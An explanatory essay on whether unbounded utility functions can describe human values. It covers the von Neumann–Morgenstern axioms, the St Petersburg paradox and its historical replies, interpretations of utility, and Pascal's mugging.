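# Can an unbounded utility function describe what a person values?

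## What a utility function is and when it is unbounded

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome so that a person always prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average. Economists use such functions to model choices, and philosophers use them to state theories of what people ought to do. A utility function is unbounded when its numbers lack an upper limit, a lower limit or both. A person whose function has no upper limit would trade any guaranteed good for a tiny chance of something good enough. Decision theorists disagree about whether such a function could accurately describe what anybody values. Some hold that human values have an upper limit, others that they have none, and a third group that value has no upper limit but a sensible person chooses among risks by some rule other than averaging.

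In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954, first published in Latin in 1738), the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined a very poor man who obtains a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying twenty thousand ducats or nothing. The ticket pays ten thousand on average, but Bernoulli thought that the poor man would be wise to sell it for nine thousand, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He concluded that a gamble's worth depends on the utility of its prizes to the person who holds it, so he replaced the average prize with the average utility.

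### From preferences to numbers

An outcome is a way things could turn out, specified in every respect the person cares about. A gamble, also called a lottery or prospect, is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains where utility numbers come from using the example of a person choosing a holiday, who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Her ranking alone doesn't tell us which risks she would take, so we offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds which she gets. Suppose that happens at 3/4. If we give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1, Bangkok must get 3/4, because 3/4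 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. We can then use these numbers to predict her other choices. A coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 1/2, so she would choose Bangkok instead. A gamble with a 9/10 chance of Cardiff and a 1/10 chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.9, so she would choose it over Bangkok.

Numbers that record only the order of a person's preferences among outcomes don't determine which of two gambles has the higher average. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble's is higher. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but it raises the second gamble's average to 5, which is now the higher one.

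The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. With 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4, and the new numbers predict exactly the same choices. In general, multiplying a utility function by a positive constant and adding another constant doesn't change the preferences it represents. A ratio of two utilities therefore has no meaning, since Cardiff's utility is 4/3 of Bangkok's on the old scale and 5/4 on the new one. Ratios of differences do have meaning, and the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both scales. *Unbounded Utility*, a dissertation by Goodsell (2023), calls an outcome of utility 6 twice as important as one of utility 3, but only after choosing a zero point. Relative to that point, a 1/4 chance of the first outcome adds as much as a 1/2 chance of the second. Rescaling also cannot turn a bounded function into an unbounded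 one, or the reverse, so whether a utility function is bounded depends on the preferences and not on the units.

All of this takes for granted that the person ranks gambles by expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 what her preferences must be like for that to hold. They laid down four conditions, or axioms. For any gambles A, B and C, in the version that a later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives, they come to this:

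- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble with probability p of A and 1 − p of C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a p chance of B with C otherwise is at least as good as a p chance of A with C otherwise.

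Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if she ranks gambles by the expected value of some function on outcomes. They also proved that this function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The proof does not settle whether the function describes her preferences or sets a standard for them.

Continuity is the axiom that bears most on very good and very bad outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though they say that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for ten dollars.

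The encyclopedia states the theorem for a finite set of outcomes, where utility is always bounded because a finite list of numbers has a largest and a smallest. Utility can be unbounded only if there are infinitely many possible outcomes, as there are if any number of happy people could exist. The theorem still holds in that case as long as each gamble has only finitely many possible outcomes. *VNM Theorem*, an article by abramdemski on the forum LessWrong, therefore builds gambles from finite sets.

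### For every chance, some outcome

Suppose the holidaymaker learns of a fourth destination, better than Cardiff. To find its utility, we look for the probability p at which she likes a gamble between the new destination, with probability p, and Amsterdam otherwise exactly as much as Cardiff for certain. The new destination's utility is then 1/p, so a chance of one in ten gives it a utility of 10, and a chance of one in a thousand gives it 1,000. Her utility function is unbounded above if, for any chance above zero, however small, some outcome is so good that she would give up a certain trip to Cardiff for that chance of it, with Amsterdam otherwise.

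Goodsell defines unbounded utility in the same way. For any probability ε, however small, there is an outcome of finite utility such that an ε chance of it is better than a certainty of utility 1. In his example, utility 1 is a future in which humanity flourishes, and utility 0 is one in which an asteroid kills everyone. If utility is unbounded above, then for a chance of one in a trillion, or any smaller chance, there is an outcome so good that a gamble between it and the asteroid is better than the certainty that humanity flourishes.

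If a person's utility function is unbounded below, then for any chance, however small, some outcome is bad enough that the person would accept a sure loss to avoid that chance of it. All the values of a bounded function lie between two fixed numbers.

The definition depends on the order of the phrases "for any chance" and "there is some outcome". Reversing their order would instead define an outcome with infinite utility, a single outcome of which any chance, however small, is worth more than a certainty of utility 1. "Every house has a door" differs from "one door belongs to every house" in the same way. With an unbounded function, every outcome can have a finite utility. A small enough chance of any given outcome is then worth less than Cardiff, and only a better outcome can beat Cardiff at that smaller chance.

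An outcome of infinite utility also violates the continuity axiom, because no gamble between it and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Cardiff. Any positive chance of the infinite outcome makes the gamble better than Cardiff, and a zero chance leaves just Amsterdam, which is worse. An unbounded function with finite values avoids this problem, since for any outcome of utility u greater than 1, a chance of 1/u makes the gamble exactly as good as Cardiff. Goodsell sets infinite utilities aside as a simplification, without denying that there could be any, and most of the dispute about unbounded utility concerns finite ones.

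### Three functions of the number of happy lives

Even if more of something good is always better, its utility need not rise without limit, because a quantity can keep rising forever and still stay below a fixed number. Suppose a person cares only about how many happy lives there are, and thinks that more are always better. Her utility for n happy lives might be n, the square root of n, or 1 − 1/(n + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. We will call these the linear, square-root and saturating functions.

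| Happy lives | Linear: n | Square-root: √n | Saturating: 1 − 1/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.9901 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.999999 |

The values in every column increase from top to bottom, so three people with these three functions would make the same choices between sure outcomes. Nobody could tell which function each person has by watching those choices. Only the saturating function is bounded.

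The three people do not all make the same choices about gambles. Suppose each can have either 100 happy lives for certain or a 1/20 chance of 10,000 happy lives and otherwise none. For the person with the linear function, the gamble has an expected utility of 500 and the certain option has a utility of 100, so she takes the gamble. With the square-root function, the gamble has an expected utility of 5 and the certain option 10, so that person declines the gamble. The person with the saturating function also declines, because the utilities are about 0.05 for the gamble and 0.99 for the certain option.

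If the chance stays at 1/20 but the prize grows, the square-root function favours the gamble once the prize exceeds 40,000 lives. If the chance drops to one in a million, a large enough prize still exists, but it has to exceed 100 trillion lives. With the linear function, it has to exceed only 100 million. With the saturating function, no prize is large enough at either chance, because the gamble's expected utility can never exceed the chance of winning. A person with this function would give up 100 certain lives only for a chance of winning above 100/101, or about 99 per cent, however large the prize.

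A person with a bounded utility function need not be as cautious as this example suggests. If we replace the saturating function, which equals n/(n + 1), with n divided by n plus a trillion, the new function also stays below 1. But for any number of lives up to many millions, it is so nearly proportional to n that a person who has it takes the 1/20 chance of 10,000 lives, just as the person with the linear function does. A bounded function has a ceiling, but it may not come near that ceiling until n is very large.

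A utility function can have diminishing returns and still be unbounded. With the square-root function, as Goodsell notes, a hundred times as many happy lives have only ten times the utility, but utility still has no limit. Bernoulli thought that a small gain in wealth adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. A logarithm grows very slowly but has no upper limit, although Goodsell names Bernoulli as the model for those who set a finite upper limit on utility.

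None of the three functions determines how much value the lives contain. Utility comes from a person's preferences among gambles, while the value of an outcome is how good it is, measured (if anyone can measure it) without reference to choices under risk. A person could therefore believe that a hundred happy lives contain a hundred times the value of one and have any of the three functions.

### The St Petersburg gamble

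If a utility function is unbounded, we can describe a gamble that has no finite expected utility even though every prize is finite. Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus raised the problem in a letter of 1713, and the mathematician Cramér put it in terms of a coin in 1728. In the usual version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins 2 dollars if that takes one toss, 4 dollars if it takes two, 8 dollars if it takes three, and so on. The average payout is infinite, yet hardly anybody would pay much to play.

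Cramér offered two replies. One was that twenty million coins are worth no more to a sensible person than ten million, which makes utility bounded. The other was that the value of money might grow as its square root, which is an unbounded function. In his version of the game, the prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, and the expected square root of the prize is about 1.7. That is the square root of about 2.9, so by this measure the game is worth about 2.9 coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives the same figure for Cramér's calculation but calls it the game's expected utility.

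The square root solves the problem only while the prizes are sums of money on that particular scale. The modern version pays in utility directly: 2 units with chance 1/2, 4 with chance 1/4, 8 with chance 1/8, and in general 2ᵏ units with chance 1/2ᵏ. The expected utility is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Each possible number of tosses adds exactly 1, so the sum grows past every finite number. If the game stops after ten tosses, with no prize for a player who has not yet seen heads, its expected utility is 10. If it stops after a thousand tosses, its expected utility is 1,000. But the player has a three in four chance of getting no more than 4 units, and only a one in 512 chance of getting at least 1,000.

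Any function with no upper limit allows such a gamble, since for each k some outcome has a utility of at least 2ᵏ. The essay *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, also from LessWrong, uses this construction. With the linear function of happy lives, the kth prize can be 2ᵏ lives. With the square-root function, those prizes give an expected utility of only about 2.4, less than that of six lives for certain, but prizes of 4ᵏ lives make the expected utility infinite again. With the saturating function, prizes of 2ᵏ lives have an expected utility of about 0.76, so someone with this function would rather have four happy lives for certain, at 0.8. No better prizes could raise the gamble's expected utility above 1.

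Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms allow an unbounded utility function if gambles may have only finitely many possible outcomes, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the St Petersburg paradox states that the axioms entail a bounded one. Every expected utility is then a finite sum, so a person can rank all gambles by an unbounded function and satisfy all four axioms. The St Petersburg gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes, so their theorem does not cover it under this restriction. Goodsell reads von Neumann and Morgenstern in this way, as placing no limit on the utility of outcomes but excluding any single gamble whose prizes rise without limit. An unbounded function conflicts with the axioms when the person must also rank gambles with infinitely many outcomes by their expected utility. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms do rule out unbounded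 functions, through a condition that von Neumann and Morgenstern did not impose.

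## Describing preferences and prescribing choices

Someone who says "my utility function is unbounded" could mean any of four things:

- The function fits the choices she makes, or would make if they came up.
- It fits her idealised preferences, meaning those she would have after full reflection and after removing any inconsistencies.
- It measures how good outcomes are.
- She ought to choose whichever option has the highest expected utility according to it.

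A person can accept one of these and reject another without contradicting herself. For example, a rescue coordinator might say that every life saved matters equally. She can either save ten people for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion people and otherwise save nobody. The long shot would save a thousand people on average, but she rescues the ten, and says she would do the same however many people the long shot might save.

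### What the coordinator chooses

The fact that she refuses a long shot at saving a trillion lives doesn't show that her utility function is bounded. She would also refuse if she had the square-root function, which is unbounded, but she would accept if the long shot might save more than ten billion billion people.

Her remark that no number would be enough implies that her utility function is bounded. Let saving nobody have utility 0 and saving ten people utility 1. If a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of people is never better than saving ten for certain, then no number of lives has a utility above a billion. An unbounded function fits her choices only if, for this chance and every smaller one, some number of lives would make her prefer the gamble.

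If her utility has a limit of a billion, she can still count lives equally in any rescue that could actually happen. Her utility could rise by the same amount with each life saved, up to almost ten billion, which is more than the number of people now alive, and then level off. She would give up saving the ten for a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million, but would still refuse the one-in-a-billion chance at any prize.

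Nobody could establish all this by watching her, because any finite list of choices that fits an unbounded function also fits a bounded one that matches the unbounded function up to the largest prize on the list and is flat beyond that. The claim is therefore about what she would do, including in cases that will never arise. Her refusals are also evidence about her utility only if she believes the stated chance. If she finds the offer less credible as the promised number grows, she might refuse every such offer and still have an unbounded function.

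What counts as an outcome also matters. Lara Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* discusses the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, home to Rome because Rome bores him, and mountaineering to home because he doesn't want to be a coward. His preferences run in a circle, which breaks the transitivity axiom. The circle disappears if staying home instead of climbing is a different outcome from staying home instead of going to Rome. But if every such difference counts, nobody can break the axioms, and some utility function will fit any behaviour. To avoid this, Broome treats two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. The philosopher Philip Pettit instead asks whether they differ in some property that the person wants or wants to avoid.

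The coordinator may hate having abandoned ten people. Failing after leaving them to die would then be a worse outcome than failing when she could have saved nobody. If that dislike has a fixed size, the long shot would have to save more people for her to choose it, but with an unbounded utility function some number would still be enough.

### What she would prefer on reflection

People's preferences are often inconsistent. In a 2009 review of the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Buchak describes a study in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. People tended to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. They also tended to prefer a one-in-three chance that nobody dies to the certain loss of 400 lives. These are the same two options in different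 words, so no function of the number of survivors, bounded or unbounded, fits both preferences.

One response, proposed in Buchak's chapter, is to infer a person's desires from the set of preferences that is closest to her own among those that satisfy the axioms. For example, someone who usually gets up at seven to run, but sometimes sleeps through the alarm, still prefers to run. "Closest" could mean the set that changes the fewest of her preferences, the set that keeps the values she would endorse when clear-headed, or the set that best fits other facts about her, including what she says.

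These approaches can give different answers for the coordinator. If we change as few of her choices as possible, we probably keep her refusals and conclude that her utility levels off. If we go by her statement that every life matters equally, we may conclude that it never does. Buchak also allows for a person of two minds, whose preferences cluster around two different ideals. The coordinator's idealised preferences are unbounded if, on reflection, she would come to accept a long shot at any probability, however small, given a large enough prize, but not if she would go on refusing. Her past choices may not settle which she would do.

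Her statement could mean several things. She may mean that it makes no difference who gets saved, which is also true of a bounded function that depends only on the number of survivors. She may mean that each further life adds the same amount of good. Or she may mean that each further life adds the same utility, so she would be indifferent between saving eleven people for certain and a coin flip between saving ten and saving twelve. She is committed to the long shot only if she means the last of these and applies it to every number of lives.

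### How good outcomes are, and what she ought to do

The coordinator's utility function is an unbounded measure of how good outcomes are only if goodness comes in amounts that have no limit and her utility rises in proportion to them. She might believe that saving a trillion people is a hundred billion times as good as saving ten, and still refuse the long shot. In *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, Broome (1992) argues that consistent preferences about risk don't by themselves make utility a measure of anybody's good. Making it one requires a further assumption, which he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that the best gamble is the one with the highest expected good. Broome thinks the hypothesis can be justified. If it is true and good is proportional to lives saved, the coordinator picked the worse option, whatever she prefers. Others accept that value has no limit but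 reject the hypothesis.

A person who refuses to maximise an unbounded utility function does not refute the claim that she ought to, just as lies do not refute a duty to be honest. But Buchak's chapter distinguishes two duties that "maximise expected utility" could express. On the narrow-scope reading, a person already has a utility function and must choose what maximises its expectation. On the wide-scope reading, she need only have preferences that some utility function represents. The axioms of expected utility theory are equivalent only to the wide-scope duty. They constrain the structure of preferences, much as logic requires beliefs to be consistent but not reasonable.

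The coordinator can meet the wide-scope duty by continuing to refuse the long shot and having a bounded utility function, or by accepting it at some number of lives and having an unbounded one. Her refusal could violate the narrow-scope duty only if the unbounded function is already hers even though her choices don't fit it. Anyone who says she ought to maximise that function therefore has to explain what, other than her choices, makes it hers or makes it the right one for her.

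### Preferences first, numbers second

The oldest version of decision theory started by assigning numerical values to outcomes, then used them to evaluate choices. The mathematician Blaise Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout in money. Bernoulli replaced money with utility but still proposed one function for everybody. Buchak's chapter points out that people may differ in how much satisfaction they get from money, and that it isn't clear anybody can find their own exact utility function by introspection.

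Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided the problem by starting with preferences rather than numbers. If a person's preferences satisfy their axioms, a theorist can then derive the numbers, as with the holidaymaker's three cities. Savage derived the probabilities from preferences as well. In his example, a cook decides whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette without knowing if the egg is rotten. If the cook's preferences among all such acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine both how likely the cook thinks the egg is to be good and how much the cook values a six-egg omelette.

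Buchak calls the view that preferences define utility "constructivism". On this view, an unbounded utility function only describes which gambles a person would take. It doesn't mean that she feels more and more strongly as the number of lives grows. A bound also can't explain why the coordinator refuses the long shot, because saying that her utility is bounded just summarises this refusal and others like it.

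Economists reached a similar position gradually. For the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, utility was pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and he listed fourteen sorts of pleasure and twelve sorts of pain. In *The transformations of utility theory* (2016), Witt traces how the economist William Stanley Jevons replaced these in 1871 with a single feeling that no outsider could measure, and how Paul Samuelson tried in 1938 to do without feelings and work from consistent choices. Witt complains that utility is now an index number and that nobody seems to know what experience it stands for. In Bentham's sense, whether utility is unbounded would depend on how intense or lasting pleasure can be, which a record of someone's gambles would not show.

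*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) defends the economists' approach, which treats preferring one option to another as choosing it, or being disposed to choose it. We usually explain actions by broad desires, such as wanting some coffee. The preferences in a decision model concern much more specific things, such as having coffee in the morning, on a day when one isn't late, with enough left for a flatmate. Thoma finds it implausible that people have a separate mental attitude to each of these. She would use the model to describe the pattern of a person's choices, and then infer the broader desires behind it. If Thoma is right, "every life matters equally" could be one of the coordinator's real attitudes without being her utility function.

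### Utility as something real

Realists hold that utility exists independently of preferences and helps to explain them. Utility might be the strength of a person's desires, or the amount of good in an outcome. Buchak distinguishes realism from the weaker view that utility is psychologically real. Functionalists, for example, hold that a desire is partly constituted by its role in producing preferences, so they think utility is real but does not exist independently of preferences.

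Suppose two coordinators make exactly the same choices, both ranking gambles by the average of the saturating function, 1 − 1/(n + 1). The first hardly cares about saving more lives after the first hundred. The second's desire to save people grows in proportion to their number, but when she faces a risk she shrinks the large numbers before averaging. For a constructivist, both have the same bounded utility function. A realist who takes utility to be strength of desire would say that the second has an unbounded function and doesn't maximise its expectation.

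The draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* similarly points out that several variants of expected utility theory can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. Buchak notes that a person can maximise the expectation of some function without maximising the expectation of her own utility function, so realists need a further principle to connect the function that the theorem produces with her actual desires. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) go further and argue that such theorems cannot provide the foundation for decision theory, whether the theory is meant to describe people or to set a standard for them.

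A realist can therefore say that the coordinator's utility is unbounded even though she refuses every long shot. But the realist then needs evidence other than her choices, such as how she describes her desires or how strongly she feels them, and a reason to think that this evidence measures utility on the right scale. A constructivist needs no such evidence, but must appeal to her idealised preferences to say that she has an unbounded utility function and fails to follow it.

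Philosophers disagree about which reading of utility suits which purpose. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that we should treat utility as psychologically real when describing people, but that a normative theory needs the reading on which utility merely represents preferences. Thoma prefers that second reading even for explaining what people do.

According to Buchak's review, Bermúdez wants decision theory to guide a person's choices, let others assess them, and explain and predict them. If a person's preferences are whatever she chooses, the theory gives little basis for criticising her choice in a new situation, such as the coordinator's one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion people. If utility measures how good outcomes are, others can assess her choice, but she cannot use the theory to decide, because she knows what is good only through her own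 beliefs. Bermúdez concludes that no version of the theory can do all three jobs and, because he thinks the jobs depend on one another, that no version can do any of them. Buchak largely accepts the first conclusion but doubts the second, since a critic may judge a choice by facts that the chooser lacked. It could then be true that the coordinator ought to take the long shot even though nothing available to her would show it.

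### Welfare and preference

In ethics, "utility" also means wellbeing, as when a utilitarian adds up everyone's utility. *Lessons from economics* points out that economists use the word both for a person's wellbeing and for the value of a function that represents her preferences, and that this leads to mistakes.

Wellbeing in this sense has no agreed scale. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to people who are badly off, might add up the square roots of everyone's wellbeing. But if someone renames those square roots "wellbeing", the same theory becomes utilitarian. This version of prioritarianism therefore differs from utilitarianism only if there is an independent way to measure wellbeing. A prioritarian could also weight people by their rank from worst off to best off, and renaming would not make that theory utilitarian.

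If each person's wellbeing lies between 0 and 1, total wellbeing cannot exceed eight billion for eight billion people, but it has no limit if any number of people could exist. This doesn't imply that anybody's preferences are unbounded, because total wellbeing is a utility function in the decision-theoretic sense only for someone who ranks gambles by its expected value. Utilitarians say that an ideal moral agent would do this, which leaves open whether that agent's ranking has to satisfy the axioms. The coordinator doesn't rank gambles this way, although she may believe that she should.

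The economist John Harsanyi connected the two meanings by proving that, under certain moral assumptions and with a fixed population, society's utility function is a sum of the functions that represent individuals' preferences. If those functions are bounded, so is the sum. The theorem doesn't determine how much each person counts, because multiplying one person's function by ten changes none of her choices but gives her ten times the weight in the sum. Bounded functions could all be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but tidiness alone is little reason to think this weighs people fairly.

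### One person's function and a society's

A participant in an online discussion has suggested that people who think their utility is unbounded confuse their own utility function with their society's. The participant argues that a person's own function levels off at roughly 150 people, which is Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many people anyone can know well. Society's function, which results from bargaining among all its members, levels off at around the present size of humanity. Someone who mistakes society's function for her own sees no reason for her concern to stop at today's population, and so concludes that it never stops. People have an incentive to make this mistake, because someone who seems to follow social norms unconditionally looks trustworthy. Larger worlds may also be more varied and interesting, but that benefit levels off too, since a reader with 10⁵⁰ books to choose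 from would hardly notice an increase to 10¹⁰⁰.

This would explain why the coordinator says that every life matters equally, which is society's norm, but follows her own preferences when she refuses the gamble. But the proposal rests on psychological plausibility rather than measurement, and refusing a one-in-a-billion chance is weak evidence for it, because people with much higher limits would refuse too. Suppose her utility for saving n people is n/(n + 150), which reaches half its maximum at 150. Saving ten people for certain then has a utility of about 0.06, so she would refuse even a one-in-twenty chance of saving a million instead. If she would accept that chance, her choices don't fit a function that levels off so early. A defender could reply that she accepts it only to look good, which could be tested only by finding out what she chooses when nobody else will know. Either way, the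 proposal doesn't support an unbounded function, because both the personal function and the social one have a limit.

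## The view that human values are bounded

Most people would say they'd never bet their lives at very long odds, whatever the prize. If someone who ranks gambles by expected utility really would refuse every such bet, her utility function has an upper limit, and we can work out how high that limit could be.

### Betting a life

Suppose a healthy woman can either go on with her ordinary life or take a gamble that gives her a prize with probability p and otherwise kills her tonight. Let dying tonight have utility 0 and her ordinary remaining life utility 1. If the prize has utility u, the gamble's expected utility is

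p × u + (1 − p) × 0 = pu

She refuses only if pu is at most 1, so u is at most 1/p. If she would refuse this chance however good the prize, then no outcome has a utility above 1/p for her. If p is one in a billion, the limit is a billion.

The rescue coordinator's refusals implied the same limit, but she might have refused partly because she couldn't bear to abandon ten people. That reason doesn't apply to a woman who declines to bet her own life.

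If an unbounded utility function describes a person's values, then however small the chance of winning a gamble, some prize would be good enough to tempt her to take it. To show that her values are bounded, it is therefore enough to find one chance of winning so small that no prize would tempt her. Goodsell, who argues for unbounded utility, admits that when the survival of humanity is at stake and the chance of winning is very small, it may seem implausible that any outcome is good enough to justify the gamble.

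A person can have large ambitions even with a limit of a billion. If her ordinary remaining life is forty years, she could value every further forty years as much as the first until she had lived for nearly forty billion years. However, if she would refuse every prize even at a one-in-a-thousand chance, her limit is a thousand, and extra years would have to start mattering less to her before she had lived for forty thousand years.

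This argument works only if she ranks gambles by expected utility. Someone who ignores very small chances, or gives them less weight than their probability, could refuse them whatever the prize, even if her values had no limit.

She also has to refuse every possible prize, including prizes for other people and prizes she has never thought of. She would probably refuse a one-in-a-billion chance of living for a million years, but it is less clear that she would refuse a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing eight billion early deaths. That chance would save eight people on average, and some people give their lives to save fewer. Nobody can run the experiment, so the evidence is what people say they would do.

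### Terrible outcomes

We can derive a lower limit in a similar way. Suppose the woman must choose between dying tonight and living her ordinary life with a probability q of some terrible fate, such as centuries of torture. If the fate has utility u, living on has an expected utility of (1 − q) × 1 + q × u, which is at least 0 as long as u is at least 1 − 1/q. If she would choose to live on no matter how terrible the fate, no outcome has a utility below 1 − 1/q. If q is one in a billion, the lower limit is −999,999,999, which is about as far below 0 as the upper limit is above it.

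People are probably less sure of this choice. Most of us would go on living with a one-in-a-billion chance of being tortured for a year. But the woman has to accept that chance of any fate, however bad, including a million years of torture for everyone alive, and many people might think they ought to die rather than take that risk. When she refuses a wonderful prize, she only misses out on something she never had. It is also easier to imagine pain that stays just as bad for another thousand years than happiness that stays just as good.

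A participant in an online discussion argued against any lower limit on utility by describing a choice between n people dying for certain and a 99.999 per cent chance that 2n people die, with no deaths otherwise. Choosing the first option seems right whatever n is. But a person who chooses it for every n must think that 2n deaths are more than 1.00001 times as bad as n deaths. Badness then grows by at least that factor each time the number of deaths doubles, so it eventually passes any limit.

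But the growth could be very slow. Even if one death has a badness of 1 and her limit is a billion, she could choose the first option through about two million doublings, when n would have more than 600,000 digits. She could therefore give the natural answer for every number she will ever picture and still have a lower limit. The same test with lives saved instead of deaths challenges an upper limit, and the same reply applies.

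The upper and lower limits don't depend on each other. Someone could think that the value of happiness levels off as there is more of it, while every extra death or year of torture is as bad as the one before. Her utility function would have an upper limit but no lower one.

### From Cramér's cap to Menger's prizes

In a 1728 letter, which appears in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), Cramer answered the St Petersburg gamble by capping the worth of money. He supposed that any sum above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) coins was worth no more to him than 2²⁴ coins. With his prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, each of the first 24 adds half a coin to the gamble's worth, which makes 12. Every later prize is worth the same 2²⁴ coins to him while its chance keeps halving, so the later prizes together add only 1 coin, and the gamble is worth 13 coins to him.

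Cramér admitted that the cap wasn't quite right, since a hundred million coins give more pleasure than ten million, though not ten times as much. Nicolas Bernoulli objected that people turn the gamble down instead because they treat a very small chance of winning as no chance at all. Cramér replied that he had never tried to guess why other people refuse, and only wanted a reason that would persuade him. He thought the cap was better for this because he could find out how much wealth he wanted by consulting himself, but could never say at what point a probability becomes zero. He was therefore using the cap to decide what a sensible person should pay, and didn't claim that it described most people.

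A cap on the value of money is also much easier to believe than a cap on the value of everything, because a rich enough person runs out of things to buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the economist Robert Aumann's 1977 reply that a prize could be an open-ended activity, such as entering a monastery, climbing a mountain or doing research that might lead to spectacular results. The encyclopedia adds the example of days in heaven, and says there is no clear reason why each further day should be worth less. Anyone who extends Cramér's cap to all outcomes has to explain why the value of these goods would be capped too.

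Daniel Bernoulli gave the St. Petersburg gamble a finite value using a logarithmic utility function, which has no upper bound. By his calculation, the gamble is worth two ducats to a person who owns nothing, about three to someone with ten ducats, about four to someone with a hundred and about six to someone with a thousand.

Bernoulli wrote that a man who risks his entire fortune is a simpleton, however much he might gain. This follows from his logarithmic utility function, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Losing everything is therefore infinitely bad, and no prize can make up for even a small chance of it. This doesn't explain why the woman won't bet her life for any prize. She risks her life slightly whenever she crosses a road, which she wouldn't do if death were infinitely bad.

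In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that a logarithm solves the problem only for the original prizes. If each further ducat adds less utility, we can raise the prizes to make up for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person whose utility is the base-10 logarithm of the prize in dollars. Prizes of 10², 10⁴, 10⁸, 10¹⁶ dollars and so on give her utilities of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, as in the version with prizes in utility. Each possible number of tosses therefore adds 1 to her expected utility, which again has no limit. If her utility rises even more slowly, as the logarithm of the logarithm, prizes of 10 to the power 10², 10 to the power 10⁴ and so on have the same effect.

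The method works against every utility function without an upper limit, but not against a bounded one. The encyclopedia's older entry says Menger argued for an upper limit. In 1970, the economist Kenneth Arrow also wrote that utility must be bounded to avoid the paradox.

Arrow's argument gives a theorist a reason to assume that utility has a limit, but it isn't yet evidence about what anybody values. A theorist could also avoid the paradox by excluding gambles with infinitely many outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows. To conclude anything about a particular person's values, we have to know which gambles she would refuse.

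Suppose she would take a guaranteed outcome of utility 20 over any St Petersburg gamble that ends after a fixed number of tosses, whatever that number is and however good the prizes are. If her utility function were unbounded, we could find prizes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the 21st toss. That gamble would have an expected utility of at least 21, so she would have to prefer it to the guaranteed outcome. Since she doesn't, her function has an upper limit. This version of Menger's argument needs only finitely many outcomes, but it relies on the same kind of refusal as the bet on a life and also assumes expected utility.

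### Pascal's mugging

Those gambles came with stated odds, but in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Pascal's Mugging*, a person has to estimate the odds herself. A stranger asks her for five dollars and threatens, if she refuses, to use powers from outside our world to kill an astronomical number of people. She thinks he is almost certainly lying. But if each death is equally bad and the number is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth outweighs five dollars.

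Yudkowsky argues that even if the threat becomes less believable as the number grows, the number can grow much faster than the threat's probability shrinks. He considers formal versions of Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis is less probable the longer the computer program needed to state it. A short program can describe a huge number. In a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers of 3 with that many levels. Each extra arrow makes the description only slightly longer, so it reduces the probability only modestly.

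*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the story into a dialogue in which the mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet with a promise instead of a threat. Pascal says that his utility function is unbounded and that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000. Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger can keep his word. He should then hand over the wallet for any promise of more than a quadrillion extra happy days. If he thinks the chance is smaller, the mugger can offer a larger but still finite number of days, as long as Pascal's doubts don't grow as fast as the offers.

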